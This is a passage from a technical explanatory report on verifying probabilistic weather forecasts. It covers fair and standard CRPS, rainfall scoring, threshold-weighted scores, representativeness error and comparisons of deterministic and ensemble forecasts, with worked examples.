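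The table shows the result of minimising the fair CRPS. The unadjusted ensemble has an expected fair CRPS of 0.564 at every size. The last column gives the quantity the fair CRPS is supposed to estimate, which is the expected CRPS of the distribution that each adjusted member follows, given the predictable part. This column and the row for thirteen members follow from Roberts's assumptions.

| Members | Spread divided by error | Expected fair CRPS | Expected CRPS of the distribution |
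|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.45 | 0.446 | 0.665 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 0.556 | 0.572 |
| 13 | 1.17 | 0.559 | 0.569 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 0.564 | 0.565 |

With three members, the fair CRPS improves by 21% even though the distribution has become 18% worse. With thirteen members, the apparent gain and the real loss are both just under 1%, but the spread is still 17% too large.

Minimising the standard CRPS instead makes the spread match the error of the ensemble mean, but the members vary too little from case to case. Their total variance is 69% of the observed variance with three members and 92% with thirteen. Roberts considers the standard CRPS a possible compromise when the weather is fairly predictable and methods that enforce reliability are unavailable. When predictability is low, as in forecasts several weeks ahead, neither score gives a good result.

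### An experiment with temperature forecasts

Roberts then tested two neural networks on ECMWF forecasts of weekly mean temperature up to six weeks ahead. Both use attention, which lets a network combine information from different parts of its input. The first, the ensemble transformer, applies attention across members, so each corrected member depends on the others. The second, the trajectory transformer, applies the same operations across forecast weeks and corrects each member separately. Roberts trained both networks on forecasts for 1959 to 2017 by minimising the fair CRPS, once with nine members and once with three drawn at random from the nine.

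The trajectory transformer gave nearly the same results with three training members as with nine, and its spread agreed with its error. The ensemble transformer did not:

| Training members | Spread divided by error, ensemble transformer | Same ratio in the simple case |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.2 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.45 |

With nine members, the ensemble transformer had a slightly lower fair CRPS than the trajectory transformer, despite having about 20% too much spread. With three members, its fair CRPS was much lower still, although its spread and error were both about ten times those of the raw forecasts. A developer who looked only at the fair CRPS would have chosen the worst of the four versions. The agreement with the simple case is only rough, but it supports Roberts's explanation that dependence between members causes the excess spread.

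Testing on new dates does not reveal the problem if the test ensemble is as small as the training ensemble. Roberts applied the networks trained on nine members to forecasts for 2018 to 2023, with either nine or 100 members, and removed the average bias to see what else had changed. With nine members, the ensemble transformer seemed to improve significantly on the raw forecasts from the second week on. With 100 members, the gain disappeared and the forecasts seemed slightly worse than the raw ones. For the trajectory transformer, the two ensemble sizes gave very similar results.

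The 100-member test covered only 24 start dates, compared with 288 for the nine-member test, so its scores are less certain. The trajectory transformer also did not greatly improve accuracy. Most of its benefit came from correcting the average bias, and without that correction its forecasts for the first week were slightly worse than the raw ones. Roberts presents it as evidence that a method can be independent of ensemble size, not as a system ready for daily use.

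The experiment used temperature, but the mechanism does not depend on the variable, so rainfall postprocessing that shares information between members can have the same fault. A low fair CRPS for such a method needs a separate reliability check to support it, such as the ratio of spread to error, and preferably a test with a much larger ensemble. AIFS-CRPS avoids this problem because its members run without exchanging information.

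### Quantiles, copies and shared starting states

For ensembles made of chosen quantiles instead of random draws, Zamo and Naveau find that the standard CRPS is accurate and the fair CRPS is too low. The fair CRPS corrects for random sampling error, which these ensembles don't have. For thirteen evenly spaced quantiles of a uniform distribution, the expected standard CRPS is only 0.3% above that of the full distribution, but the expected fair CRPS is 8.0% below it, which would look like a real gain in skill.

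Zamo and Naveau also warn that some quantile regression software can produce quantiles only at certain probability levels. For any other level, it returns the quantile at the nearest lower available level, which fills the ensemble with repeated values. In one of their data sets, requesting 1,002 quantiles gave only about 100 different values on average. If fewer than about 30 levels are available, they advise against using the CRPS of single forecasts and recommend caution even with average scores. With more levels, interpolating between the distinct values before scoring removes most of the error.

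Copied members bias the fair CRPS in the other direction. The 200-member wind-speed ensemble described earlier was built by perturbing ten forecasts. If the perturbations were negligible, it would consist of ten values, each repeated twenty times. The fair CRPS is calculated as if these were 200 separate draws, so it makes almost no correction. If the ten forecasts are reliable, the expected fair CRPS of the 200 members is 9.5% above the expected CRPS of an unlimited ensemble, whereas the fair CRPS of the original ten is unbiased.

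Reused starting states cause a related problem, because the fair CRPS assumes that every new member would differ from the existing ones as much as they differ from each other. Suppose thirteen forecasts start from thirteen different states, and two forecasts from the same state would on average be half as far apart as two from different states. Unlimited forecasts from those thirteen states would then remove only half of the small-ensemble bias, while the fair CRPS removes all of it. *GenCast* keeps the standard CRPS and uncorrected Brier scores because its forecasts reuse starting states.

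Combining separately trained models has a smaller effect of this kind. WeatherNext 3 uses two trained versions of its network, and members from the same version share that version's errors. If each version produces half of a 64-member ensemble, 50.8% of member pairs combine different versions, compared with the 50% expected if each member's version were chosen at random. The resulting bias in the fair CRPS is negligible, but it would be larger in a four-member ensemble.

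### Choosing between the scores

For random ensembles, Zamo and Naveau recommend using the standard CRPS to evaluate the ensemble as issued and the fair CRPS to evaluate the system that produced it. The standard CRPS is appropriate for a reservoir manager who receives thirteen members and takes "four of thirteen" as a probability of 31%, because the manager bears the consequences of having only thirteen. The fair CRPS is better for a developer who tests a system with thirteen members but will run it with fifty, provided that the members are independent.

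Published evaluations use both the fair and the standard CRPS. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses the fair CRPS so that the average score does not depend on ensemble size. WeatherNext 3 is trained with the fair CRPS and evaluated with the standard CRPS. This is consistent because training should shape the underlying distribution, while evaluation describes the ensemble as issued.

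A single deterministic forecast (M = 1) has a standard CRPS, equal to its absolute error, but no fair CRPS, because the spread term becomes zero divided by zero. A different formula would not help, because Ferro proves that the only fair scores for one member are trivial ones that do not depend on the forecast. The expected score of a random yes-or-no forecast is a weighted average of the expected scores for "yes" and "no", so a score that depends on the forecast can reward always giving the better answer over drawing one at random.

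The scoringrules software library uses the standard CRPS unless the user asks for the fair one, on the grounds that people usually have to make decisions from the members they have. The scores package offers both, under the options `ecdf` (standard) and `fair`. The "probability weighted moment" form equals the fair CRPS in Zamo and Naveau's paper, but scoringrules rescales it to give the standard CRPS, so the name alone doesn't identify which score was computed.

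The fair CRPS formula in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* has no factor of 2 in the divisor of the spread term, which is correct only if the sum counts each pair of members once. Counting each pair in both orders would give the thirteen members a score of 0.154 mm on the day with 4 mm of rain, instead of the correct 1.615 mm. An implementation can also be checked against the example of ten temperatures in the scores tutorial, which has a fair CRPS of 1.056 degrees.

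## What does rainfall do to the score?

The CRPS remains proper for rainfall, but its average depends mostly on a small share of wet places and days. It also barely responds to errors in the forecast probabilities of the most extreme amounts. Rainfall observations are uncertain too, which can make a good ensemble look too narrow.

*Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2017) describes rainfall as a mixture of exact zeros and skewed positive amounts. The chance of exceeding a large amount may fall as a power of that amount, much more slowly than the exponential fall of many standard distributions. Rain also varies sharply over short distances, so a forecast that predicts the right storm in the wrong place can be penalized both where it predicted the storm and where the storm occurred.

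### Dry cells and wet regions

If every member and the observation are dry, the CRPS is zero. Suppose that 90% of the cells on a map are like this and the other 10% have a mean CRPS of 2 mm. The mean for the map is 0.2 mm, and extending the map over a desert would lower it further without any change in the forecasts. The ratio between two systems' scores would stay the same as long as both were exactly right in the added cells. (A forecast of no rain anywhere also profits from dry cells, which matters when comparing single forecasts with ensembles.)

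However, a model that puts 0.1 mm into every member in the dry cells adds 0.09 mm to the map's mean CRPS, nearly half as much as all the errors in the wet cells. Some of this penalty may be an artefact of the instrument. The French radar data that Meignin, Mallet and Viltard (2026) use in *RainFlow* to evaluate rain estimates from satellite images come in steps of 0.12 mm/h, with no values between zero and 0.12 mm/h. Meignin and colleagues therefore count anything below 0.12 mm/h as dry, in the observations and in every model. Setting such amounts to zero before computing the CRPS would avoid penalising a model for drizzle that the radar data cannot show.

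Wet regions can dominate the mean CRPS. Multiplying all forecast and observed amounts by ten multiplies the CRPS by ten, so errors of the same relative size count ten times as much in a region with ten times the rain. For example, an existing system might score 0.2 mm in a dry region and 4 mm in a wet region of equal area. A new system that is 20% better in the dry region and 5% worse in the wet one raises the overall mean from 2.10 to 2.18 mm, so it looks about 4% worse. That mean is a fair summary for someone who cares about total millimetres, but it hides the improvement that matters to a farmer in the dry region. Separate skill scores for the two regions would be useful to both.

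### The formula for a normal distribution

Some verification guides present the CRPS using its closed formula for a normal distribution. The Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Probabilistic Forecasts* does so, but warns that the formula suits temperature and pressure and gives misleading results for precipitation. For example, the thirteen members have a mean of 2 mm and a standard deviation of 2.72 mm, and a normal distribution with these values gives a 23% chance of negative rainfall.

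| Observed (mm) | CRPS of the members (mm) | CRPS from the normal formula (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 1.197 |
| 4 | 1.728 | 1.197 |
| 9 | 5.651 | 5.475 |

The normal curve is symmetric about 2 mm, so a dry day and a day with 4 mm get the same score, although nearly half the members were dry. Forecasters who want a smooth distribution can use one that allows for zeros, such as a gamma distribution shifted to the left, with all the probability below 0 mm moved to 0 mm.

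### Why not score only the days with heavy rain?

After a flood, people ask how good the forecasts were on the days when heavy rain fell. Averaging the CRPS over only those days gives an improper score, because it rewards forecasters for predicting heavy rain every day.

Suppose the thirteen-member distribution is the true one each day. Then more than 5 mm falls on two days in thirteen, either 6 or 9 mm. A forecaster who exaggerates gives 6 mm and 9 mm a 50% chance each, every day.

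| Forecast | Mean CRPS, days above 5 mm | Mean CRPS, all days |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 4.38 mm | 1.35 mm |
| Always 6 or 9 mm | 0.75 mm | 4.98 mm |

If the score is calculated only for days when heavy rain fell, the forecast that scores best is the distribution of rainfall on those days, but nobody knows in advance which days they will be.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, named this problem and showed that it also affects forecasts of a single value. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part and issued it. Another, the "extremist", issued the same value plus 2.5, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all cases, the first forecaster had a mean absolute error of 0.64 and the extremist 2.51. For outcomes above 1.64, roughly the largest 5%,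 the extremist had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. The effect is strongest when the weather is hard to predict, because a good forecast then stays closer to the average and falls short of most extremes.

Leutbecher notes that multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the observed value makes it improper. Selecting only heavy-rain days is a special case, with weights of 0 and 1. Adding extra rainy scenes to a test set is a milder case. A model with correct probabilities for ordinary weather would look too dry on that test set. Meignin and colleagues oversample rain in their data, so they use the resulting frequencies only to compare models.

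Analysts can still study subsets if they select them by something known beforehand, such as the season, the region or the forecast itself. Meignin and colleagues grouped their satellite-based estimates by cloud-top temperature, an input to their model. They found that the model underestimates both the amount and the variability of rain under the coldest clouds, a fault that was not visible in scores over all pixels.

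### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The proper way to emphasise heavy rain is to put the weight on the rainfall amount z inside the integral and keep every day:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz .$$

Gneiting and Ranjan proposed the threshold-weighted CRPS in 2011. The weight w(z) applied to the Brier score at each rainfall amount z must not be negative, and the analyst has to choose it without looking at the outcome. The simplest choice is 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, which keeps only the Brier scores for amounts above the threshold.

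For the day with 4 mm of rain and a threshold of 5 mm, only two rectangles of the earlier table remain. The squared gap is 4/169 from 5 to 6 mm and 1/169 from 6 to 9 mm, so

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}=\frac{4}{169}\times 1+\frac{1}{169}\times 3=\frac{7}{169}\approx 0.041\ \text{mm},$$

out of a total CRPS of 1.728 mm. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, describe an equivalent calculation that needs no integral. Raise every value below the threshold to the threshold, for the members and the observation alike, and compute the ordinary CRPS. Eleven members become 5 mm, the other two stay at 6 and 9 mm, and the observation becomes 5 mm. The mean distance is 5/13 and the spread term is 116/338, which again leaves 7/169.

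The threshold-weighted score is 0.041 mm for any observation up to 5 mm, so the two members above the threshold incur the same small false-alarm penalty whether the day was dry or had 4 mm of rain. If 9 mm falls, the score is 3.272 mm. Penalising false alarms removes the incentive to exaggerate. If rainfall follows the thirteen-member distribution, forecasting that distribution gives an expected score of 0.343 mm, compared with 1.596 mm for a forecaster who always predicts 6 or 9 mm.

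The fair version gives 0.013 mm instead of 0.041 mm on the day with 4 mm, mainly because it does not penalise a lone wrong member. Often only one member exceeds a high threshold, so this weakness affects a larger part of the score there. The fair version is still preferable for rare amounts if it is averaged over many days and the members are independent, because the standard version gives better scores to small ensembles that leave those amounts out.

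The threshold-weighted CRPS also ignores any difference between forecasts below the threshold, so it should be reported alongside the ordinary CRPS. Raising the threshold never increases the score for a given forecast and observation, so a lower value at 50 mm than at 20 mm doesn't indicate skill. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore use a skill score to compare systems at each threshold. Their thresholds are local temperature and wind records and values beyond them. They use the ECMWF ensemble as the reference because a climatology built from the same data would give zero probability to anything above the record.

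They also split each mean score into the part from cases that exceeded the threshold and the part from cases that did not, dividing both by the total number of cases. The split shows which cases produce a difference in score, without discarding any days. In the rainfall example, days above 5 mm contribute 90% of the expected score of 0.343 mm. In their results, some gains of machine-learning models over the ECMWF ensemble came mainly from cases without a record, that is, from fewer false alarms.

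The ranking of forecasts can depend on the threshold. In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) simulated skewed outcomes with a known distribution. The correct forecast always ranked first, as it must with a proper score, but a climatological forecast and one that overstated all amounts by 50% swapped ranks at a threshold near the 96th percentile. Forecasters who choose the threshold afterwards can pick one that favours their own system, so it should be chosen beforehand, preferably by the people who use the forecasts.

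### Scoring the logarithm or the square root

Some studies transform the rainfall before scoring it, so that the wettest cases do not dominate. The CRPS stays proper under any fixed, increasing transformation applied to both members and observations. Taillardat and colleagues show that the weighted CRPS with weight w equals the ordinary CRPS of values transformed by the running integral of w. Scoring log(1 + rainfall) therefore gives the amount z a weight of 1/(1 + z), and scoring the square root gives it a weight of 1/(2√z). Both transformations put more weight on light rain than on heavy rain, the reverse of a threshold-weighted score for heavy rain.

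On the day with 4 mm, amounts below 2 mm supply 34% of the thirteen members' CRPS in millimetres but 52% of their CRPS for log(1 + rainfall). If the thirteen-member distribution is true, doubling every forecast amount raises the expected CRPS in millimetres by twice as much as halving every amount does. With log(1 + rainfall), the increases are 0.040 and 0.033, a ratio of only 1.2. A logarithmic score measures relative error, so it suits a user for whom 2 mm instead of 1 mm is a serious mistake. For a flood forecaster, it gives too little weight to the difference between 50 and 100 mm.

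Zero has no logarithm, and the usual remedy introduces an arbitrary constant. In *Latent diffusion models for generative precipitation nowcasting with accurate uncertainty quantification*, Leinonen, Hamann and colleagues (2023) replace zero with 0.02 mm/h. This makes the step from dry to 1 mm/h as large as the step from 1 to 50 mm/h, and a smaller constant would make it larger. On German radar data, the three systems they tested had similar scores in mm/h and differed somewhat more on the logarithmic scale. Their own system, which they had trained on the logarithm of rainfall, scored best on the logarithmic scale in most situations. A paper that reports a logarithmic CRPS should therefore state the constant and also give the score in millimetres. The square root is defined at zero, so it needs no such constant.

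### Can an average score tell extreme tails apart?

Taillardat and colleagues proved in 2019 that no weighting of the CRPS guarantees that a forecast with a nearly optimal expected score has the right extreme tail. The tail here means how the probability of exceeding a rainfall amount behaves as that amount grows without limit. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended the result to every proper score with finite expected values.

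The proof mixes the true distribution G with a distribution F that has a heavier tail. The mixed forecast follows F with a small probability λ and G otherwise. However small λ is, the mixture has the heavy tail of F, because G contributes almost nothing far enough out. Yet as λ shrinks, the expected score of the mixture approaches that of G. For the CRPS, this follows because the mixture's divergence from G is λ² times that of F.

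Suppose true daily rainfall is exponential with a mean of 10 mm, so the chance of more than 200 mm is about one in 500 million. A forecast combines 99% of this true distribution with 1% of a heavy-tailed distribution that exceeds x mm with probability 1/(1 + x/20)². The forecast gives more than 200 mm a chance of about one in 12,000, a huge error for anyone designing a dam. Yet its expected CRPS is 5.00006 mm, compared with 5 mm for the true distribution. The difference would take about 370,000 independent days, or a thousand years of daily forecasts, to reach twice its standard error.

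Weighting helps somewhat in this example. With a threshold of 100 mm, the mixture's expected score is 0.7% worse than the correct one, compared with 0.001% for the ordinary CRPS. But only one day in 22,000 exceeds 100 mm, so the comparison would still need a very large sample.

The theorem shows that a forecast with almost the best CRPS can still have the wrong extreme tail. Any particular wrong forecast still has a worse expected CRPS than the true distribution, and a large error at 50 mm can show up in an ordinary sample. The theorem also applies to the logarithmic score, wherever the expected values are finite, so it is not a reason to prefer another score.

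Taillardat and colleagues add a less convincing argument. They multiply the scale and tail parameter of a heavy-tailed forecast by the same factor, and state that the score cannot distinguish factors of ½ and 2 because both give about 0.7. Their formula gives 0.68 for ½ and 0.79 for 2, against 0.58 for the correct forecast. Factors of ½ and 1.63 do score the same, although the amount with a 1% chance of being exceeded is 2.6 for ½ and 11.2 for 1.63, when the correct value is 5.8. But such ties occur with any score that is best at the truth and worsens on both sides. A plot of forecast against observed exceedance frequencies would show the direction of the error.

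Several remedies are available:

- Score something less extreme. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often need a high quantile, such as the amount with a 1% chance of exceedance, and not the limiting shape of the tail. Quantiles have proper scores of their own.
- Estimate the tail separately. In their 2017 study of 87 French stations, Taillardat and colleagues fitted most of one distribution's parameters by minimising the CRPS, but estimated its tail shape at each station by another method.
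- Examine the whole distribution of CRPS values on days with extreme observations instead of their mean. Taillardat and colleagues (2019) measure how far this distribution lies from the one that a climatological forecast would produce, and convert the distance into an index that is normally between 0 and 1.

In tests on six-hour rainfall forecasts for France, the index favoured the postprocessing methods with an explicit model of heavy rain. However, it selects days by their outcome, so it is again subject to the forecaster's dilemma. In a simulation, the forecast that overstated all amounts by 50% received the highest index value and had to be excluded because it was not calibrated. The index is usable only after a separate check of the forecasts' reliability.

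### Thirteen members and a one-in-a-hundred event

If an event has a 1% chance and the thirteen ensemble members are independent, there is an 88% chance that none of them predicts it, and the ensemble then gives it a probability of zero. Otherwise the ensemble gives it a probability of at least 1/13, or 7.7%, so no single forecast can give it a probability of 1%. The ensemble's 99th percentile is its largest member, which is usually too low.

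A large rise in risk is easier to detect than a small one. If an event has a 1% chance, at least one of 13 members shows it 12% of the time. This rises to 23% for a 2% chance and 75% for a 10% chance. An ensemble of this size can give some warning that a day is unusually dangerous, but it can hardly distinguish a normal day from one with twice the normal risk.

Over many days, the small number of observed events limits the evaluation more than the number of members does. In 1,000 independent days, thirteen members per day give about 130 forecasts of the event, with a standard deviation of 11. The event itself happens about ten times, with a standard deviation of 3. If the ensemble forecast it 130 times, an average of ten per member, and it occurred 14 times, the difference could easily be chance. Adding members would not make the observed count less uncertain. *Distributional Regression with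 Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* also notes that evaluating rare events can require large samples even with a suitable score.

### A gauge is not a grid cell

A rain gauge measures rainfall at a point, while a weather model predicts an average over a grid cell that may be 18 km wide. Meteorologists call the difference representativeness error. Gauge readings vary more than cell averages, so an ensemble that is reliable for the averages looks too narrow when compared with gauges. A developer may then add unnecessary spread to the ensemble.

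Ben Bouallegue, Haiden and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts*, measured the error by comparing single gauges with the average of at least five gauges in the same area, using about 5,000 European readings a day over four months. They fitted a shifted gamma distribution to the point amounts. For an 18 km cell with average rainfall x, the distribution's mean is almost equal to x and its standard deviation is 2√x, with amounts in millimetres per day. Estimates from American radar and from a fine-scale model gave similar parameters, though with less variability.

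If the cell average is 4 mm, the standard deviation is also 4 mm and the fitted distribution is nearly exponential. About 22% of points in the cell get less than 1 mm and 8% get more than 10 mm. Even if all thirteen members forecast the cell average exactly, their expected CRPS against a gauge is 2.94 mm.

The remedy is to make the forecast describe the same quantity as the observation. Ben Bouallegue and colleagues replace each member with a random draw from the distribution of point amounts for that member's value. In the 4 mm example, this lowers the expected standard CRPS to 2.15 mm with thirteen members, and to 2 mm with an unlimited number. The draws add noise to the score of a small ensemble. Taking several draws from each member reduces the noise, but draws from the same member are not independent, so the fair CRPS should not treat them as separate members.

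They applied the method to ECMWF forecasts of daily rainfall in Europe for the summer of 2018:

| Result | One day ahead | Longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in CRPS | 12% | Not significant after day 7 |
| Share of total spread due to representativeness | Up to 45% | About 15% after day 10 |

The effect fades because the forecast's own uncertainty grows. The adjustment reduced the Brier score one day ahead by up to 22% for rainfall of more than 1 mm in a day. For more than 20 mm, the forecast probabilities remained unreliable after the adjustment, which suggests faults in the forecasting system itself.

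The 12% gain is an estimate that depends on the error model. It fell to 9% when the error model used a lower variability, closer to that in the radar and fine-scale model data. The error model also uses the same parameters for all weather, although rainfall varies more within a grid cell in scattered showers than in steady rain. The gain does not mean that the weather model improved, because perturbing the members is a form of postprocessing. A comparison between systems is fair only if each one receives the perturbation that suits its own grid.

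*Accounting for representativeness in the verification of ensemble forecasts* (2020), an ECMWF memorandum by Ben Bouallegue, covers the centre's ensemble forecasts from 2004 to 2019. The grid spacing shrank from 80 to 18 km in that period, so the perturbations used to account for the mismatch between a point and a grid cell had to shrink too. Without this adjustment, part of an apparent long-term gain against gauges may come from the smaller mismatch.

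Gridded observations avoid the mismatch but have errors of their own, and the choice of observations can change which model ranks higher. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, some models swapped ranks when only the data used as the truth changed. That test covered temperature and wind. Radar, gauges and reanalyses (model reconstructions of past weather) often disagree about rainfall, so a ranking that holds for only one of them is weak evidence that one model is better.

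## Can one deterministic forecast be compared with a generative ensemble?

Studies of generative models usually compare the CRPS of the ensemble with the MAE of a deterministic forecast, because the two scores are equal when an ensemble has one member. This is a valid comparison of the forecasts as issued, but it does not show that one model has more information about the weather, because an ensemble usually scores better than a single value even when both use the same information. Where rain is unlikely, however, a forecast of no rain can score better than a perfect small ensemble.

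*Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) lists easy comparison between deterministic and ensemble forecasts among the merits of the CRPS. *A Scale-Adaptive Framework for Joint Spatiotemporal Super-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (2026), which concerns rainfall, proves the identity that makes this comparison possible. In *RainAtlas*, Lemaire, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) use the identity to compare a deterministic network with four generative models that add fine detail to coarse rainfall maps.

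Taken literally, a deterministic forecast of 2 mm gives that amount a probability of 100%, and its absolute error is the correct CRPS. A reservoir manager who receives only "2 mm" learns nothing about the risk of 20 mm, so it is reasonable for the forecast to score worse than an ensemble. But few users take the forecast literally, because they remember how far off earlier ones have been. A comparison of how much information users get from each forecast has to allow for that experience.

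### The same information, different scores

Suppose two forecasters both know that tomorrow's value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One issues a single value and the other issues an ensemble.

| Forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Best single value | 0.798 |
| One random member | 1.128 |
| Thirteen random members | 0.608 |
| Unlimited members | 0.564 |

For a standard normal distribution, the best single forecast is the centre, which has an expected absolute error of √(2/π). An infinitely large ensemble drawn from the same distribution has an expected score of half the average distance between two independent outcomes, or 1/√π. The expected score is one thirteenth higher with thirteen members and twice as high with one random member.

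The thirteen-member ensemble thus looks 24% better than the single forecast, although both use the same information. A three-member ensemble also beats the best single value, but a two-member ensemble, which scores 0.846, does not.

For any rainfall distribution, the best single forecast has an expected CRPS between one and two times that of an unlimited ensemble drawn from it. The upper limit is two because a random draw scores exactly twice as much as the ensemble on average, and the median scores no worse than a random draw. The ratio is two on a day with equal chances of 0 and 20 mm, when any single forecast from 0 to 20 mm has an expected error of 10 mm and the full distribution has an expected CRPS of 5 mm. A generative model with a CRPS 30% below a deterministic model's MAE may therefore have no additional information.

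### When a forecast of no rain wins

Now suppose the chance of rain is 10% and wet amounts follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 mm. All the forecasts in the table use this distribution.

| Forecast | Expected score (mm) |
|---|---|
| Always dry (the median) | 0.100 |
| Always 0.1 mm (the mean) | 0.181 |
| One random member | 0.190 |
| Thirteen random members | 0.102 |
| Unlimited members | 0.095 |

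An ensemble of thirteen members drawn from the true distribution scores slightly worse than a forecast of no rain. That forecast needs no model, because 0 mm is the median wherever the chance of rain is below 50%.

To find when this happens, let p be the chance of rain and μ the mean wet amount. The dry forecast has an expected error of pμ. With exponential amounts, two independent outcomes differ by μ on average if at least one is wet, which has probability p(2 − p). A perfect ensemble of M members therefore has an expected standard CRPS of

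$$\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)\frac{p(2-p)\mu}{2},$$

and the dry forecast scores better when

$$p<\frac{2}{M+1}.$$

The limit is 22% for eight members, one in seven for thirteen, and 3.9% for fifty. It also depends on the wet amounts. It would be 1/(M + 1) if every wet day had the same amount, and above 2/(M + 1) if the amounts were more unequal than in an exponential distribution.

Distinguishing between days does not help the ensemble beat the dry forecast if the chance of rain is below the limit on every day. Suppose the chance is 1% on half the days and 13% on the others. Thirteen members drawn from each day's correct distribution score 0.071 mm on average, slightly worse than the dry forecast's 0.070 mm.

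Hourly rainfall maps are mostly dry. Lemaire and colleagues randomly sampled map sections about 512 km across. Rain covered more than half the cells in fewer than 1% of the sections from the United States and East Asia, and in 9% of those from Europe.

Under the fair CRPS, a perfect ensemble of any size beats the dry forecast, but only by 5% in this example. In general, the percentage margin is half the chance of rain. Any rainfall comparison that uses the MAE should therefore include a forecast of zero everywhere, to show how much of a deterministic model's score requires no skill.

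### What the deterministic model learned to forecast

Forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected squared error, and forecasting the median gives the lowest expected absolute error. Arnold and colleagues state the first result, along with a result for quantiles that implies the second. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast the mean, and one trained on absolute error learns to forecast the median. The mean and median are equal for a normal distribution, but they differ in the rainfall example, where the network trained on squared error would have an MAE of 0.181 mm and the one trained on absolute error 0.100 mm. An ensemble of thirteen perfect members scores 43% better than the first network and 2% worse than the second, even though all three forecasts are based on the same information.

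*RainAtlas*, for example, trained its deterministic network on squared error and scored it by MAE. However, training on squared error does not guarantee that a network forecasts the mean correctly. A correct forecast of the mean has no bias, but this network was too dry on average in all three regions. Its handicap may therefore differ from the one calculated here.

A physics-based model has no training loss. If a single run contains realistic showers, it may resemble a random member more than a mean or a median. In the normal example, a random member scores 1.128, which is worse than the median's 0.798. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, warn that scoring forecasts by a loss that only the machine-learning models could train on may unduly favour those models. This problem also affects comparisons between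 two deterministic models.

### A fair CRPS beside an absolute error

Some studies score the ensemble with the fair CRPS and the single forecast with its MAE. Lemaire and colleagues do this with eight members, arguing that the spread term vanishes when there is only one. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* also ignores the term for a single forecast. Only the ensemble's score is then corrected for ensemble size, because a single forecast has no fair CRPS. For eight reliable members, this correction lowers the expected score by 11%.

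One argument for this practice is that a deterministic model always gives the same value from the same input, so its score with unlimited runs would still be its MAE. The comparison is then between the scores both systems would have with unlimited runs, although nobody receives an unlimited ensemble.

The argument fails when the single forecast is one of many runs that could have turned out differently. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling* compares the ECMWF ensemble with its own unperturbed control run. If that run behaved like a random member of a reliable ensemble, its expected MAE would be twice the ensemble's fair CRPS. The size conversion that Ferro and colleagues give for reliable ensembles would halve the MAE and remove the difference. But halving the MAE would be wrong for a forecast of the median. In the normal example, it would lower the median's score from 0.798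 to 0.399, below the true distribution's score of 0.564.

A skill score can hide the same mismatch. The climatology in *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling* is a single value for each grid cell, the mean of past rainfall. In the rainfall example, this kind of baseline scores 0.181 mm. An ensemble drawn at random from past rainfall has an expected fair CRPS of 0.095 mm, so its skill score against that baseline is about 0.48, even though it has no information about the day. The baseline for an ensemble should be the whole distribution of past rainfall.

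### Giving the single forecast a distribution

Several remedies are possible. The table applies them to the normal example, where a comparison of information should end in a tie.

| Method of comparison | Single forecast | Thirteen members |
|---|---|---|
| MAE against standard CRPS | 0.798 | 0.608 |
| MAE against fair CRPS | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| MAE against MAE of the ensemble mean | 0.798 | 0.828 |
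| MAE against MAE of one random member | 0.798 | 1.128 |
| CRPS after adding past errors, against fair CRPS | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Standard CRPS, thirteen draws after adding past errors | 0.608 | 0.608 |

Only dressing methods, which add past errors to the single forecast, produce a tie. If earlier observations were 2 mm below, equal to and 3 mm above the forecast, a new forecast of 5 mm becomes a distribution of 3, 5 and 8 mm. This simple version works badly for rainfall because it can produce negative amounts and because errors are usually larger on wet days. A better version uses the amounts that fell after similar forecasts.

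*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) does this without requiring the analyst to decide which forecasts are similar. It applies the isotonic method described earlier to an archive of single forecasts and their outcomes. Single values can always be ordered, so a higher forecast never gets a drier distribution.

Suppose forecasts of 0, 1, 2 and 5 mm were followed by observations of 0, 3, 1 and 6 mm. More rain fell after the 1 mm forecast than after the 2 mm forecast, so the method gives both forecasts the same distribution, with equal chances of 1 and 3 mm. The 0 and 5 mm forecasts become forecasts of 0 and 6 mm with probability 1. The MAE of the original forecasts is 1 mm, and the mean CRPS of the converted ones is 0.25 mm.

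Gneiting and colleagues call this mean the potential CRPS when the same cases are used for the conversion and the scoring. It stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the forecast values, so a model gets the same score for forecasting the mean as for the median if such a change turns one into the other. They tested this on 10,000 simulated cases with four forecasts based on the same information, including the mean, the median and the 90th percentile. The MAE ranged from 5.00 for the median to 9.79 for the 90th percentile, but the potential CRPS was 3.52 for all four.

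Conversion cannot restore information that the single value has lost. Suppose the chance of rain is 2% on half the days and 40% on the others, with the same wet amounts as before. A network that forecasts the median gives 0 mm every day, while one that forecasts the mean gives 0.02 mm on the first group of days and 0.4 mm on the second.

| Network forecasts | MAE (mm) | CRPS after conversion (mm) |
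|---|---|---|
| The median | 0.210 | 0.188 |
| The mean | 0.288 | 0.170 |

The network with the worse MAE contains more information. After conversion, it matches an unlimited ensemble that has the correct distribution for each day.

### How far to trust the converted score

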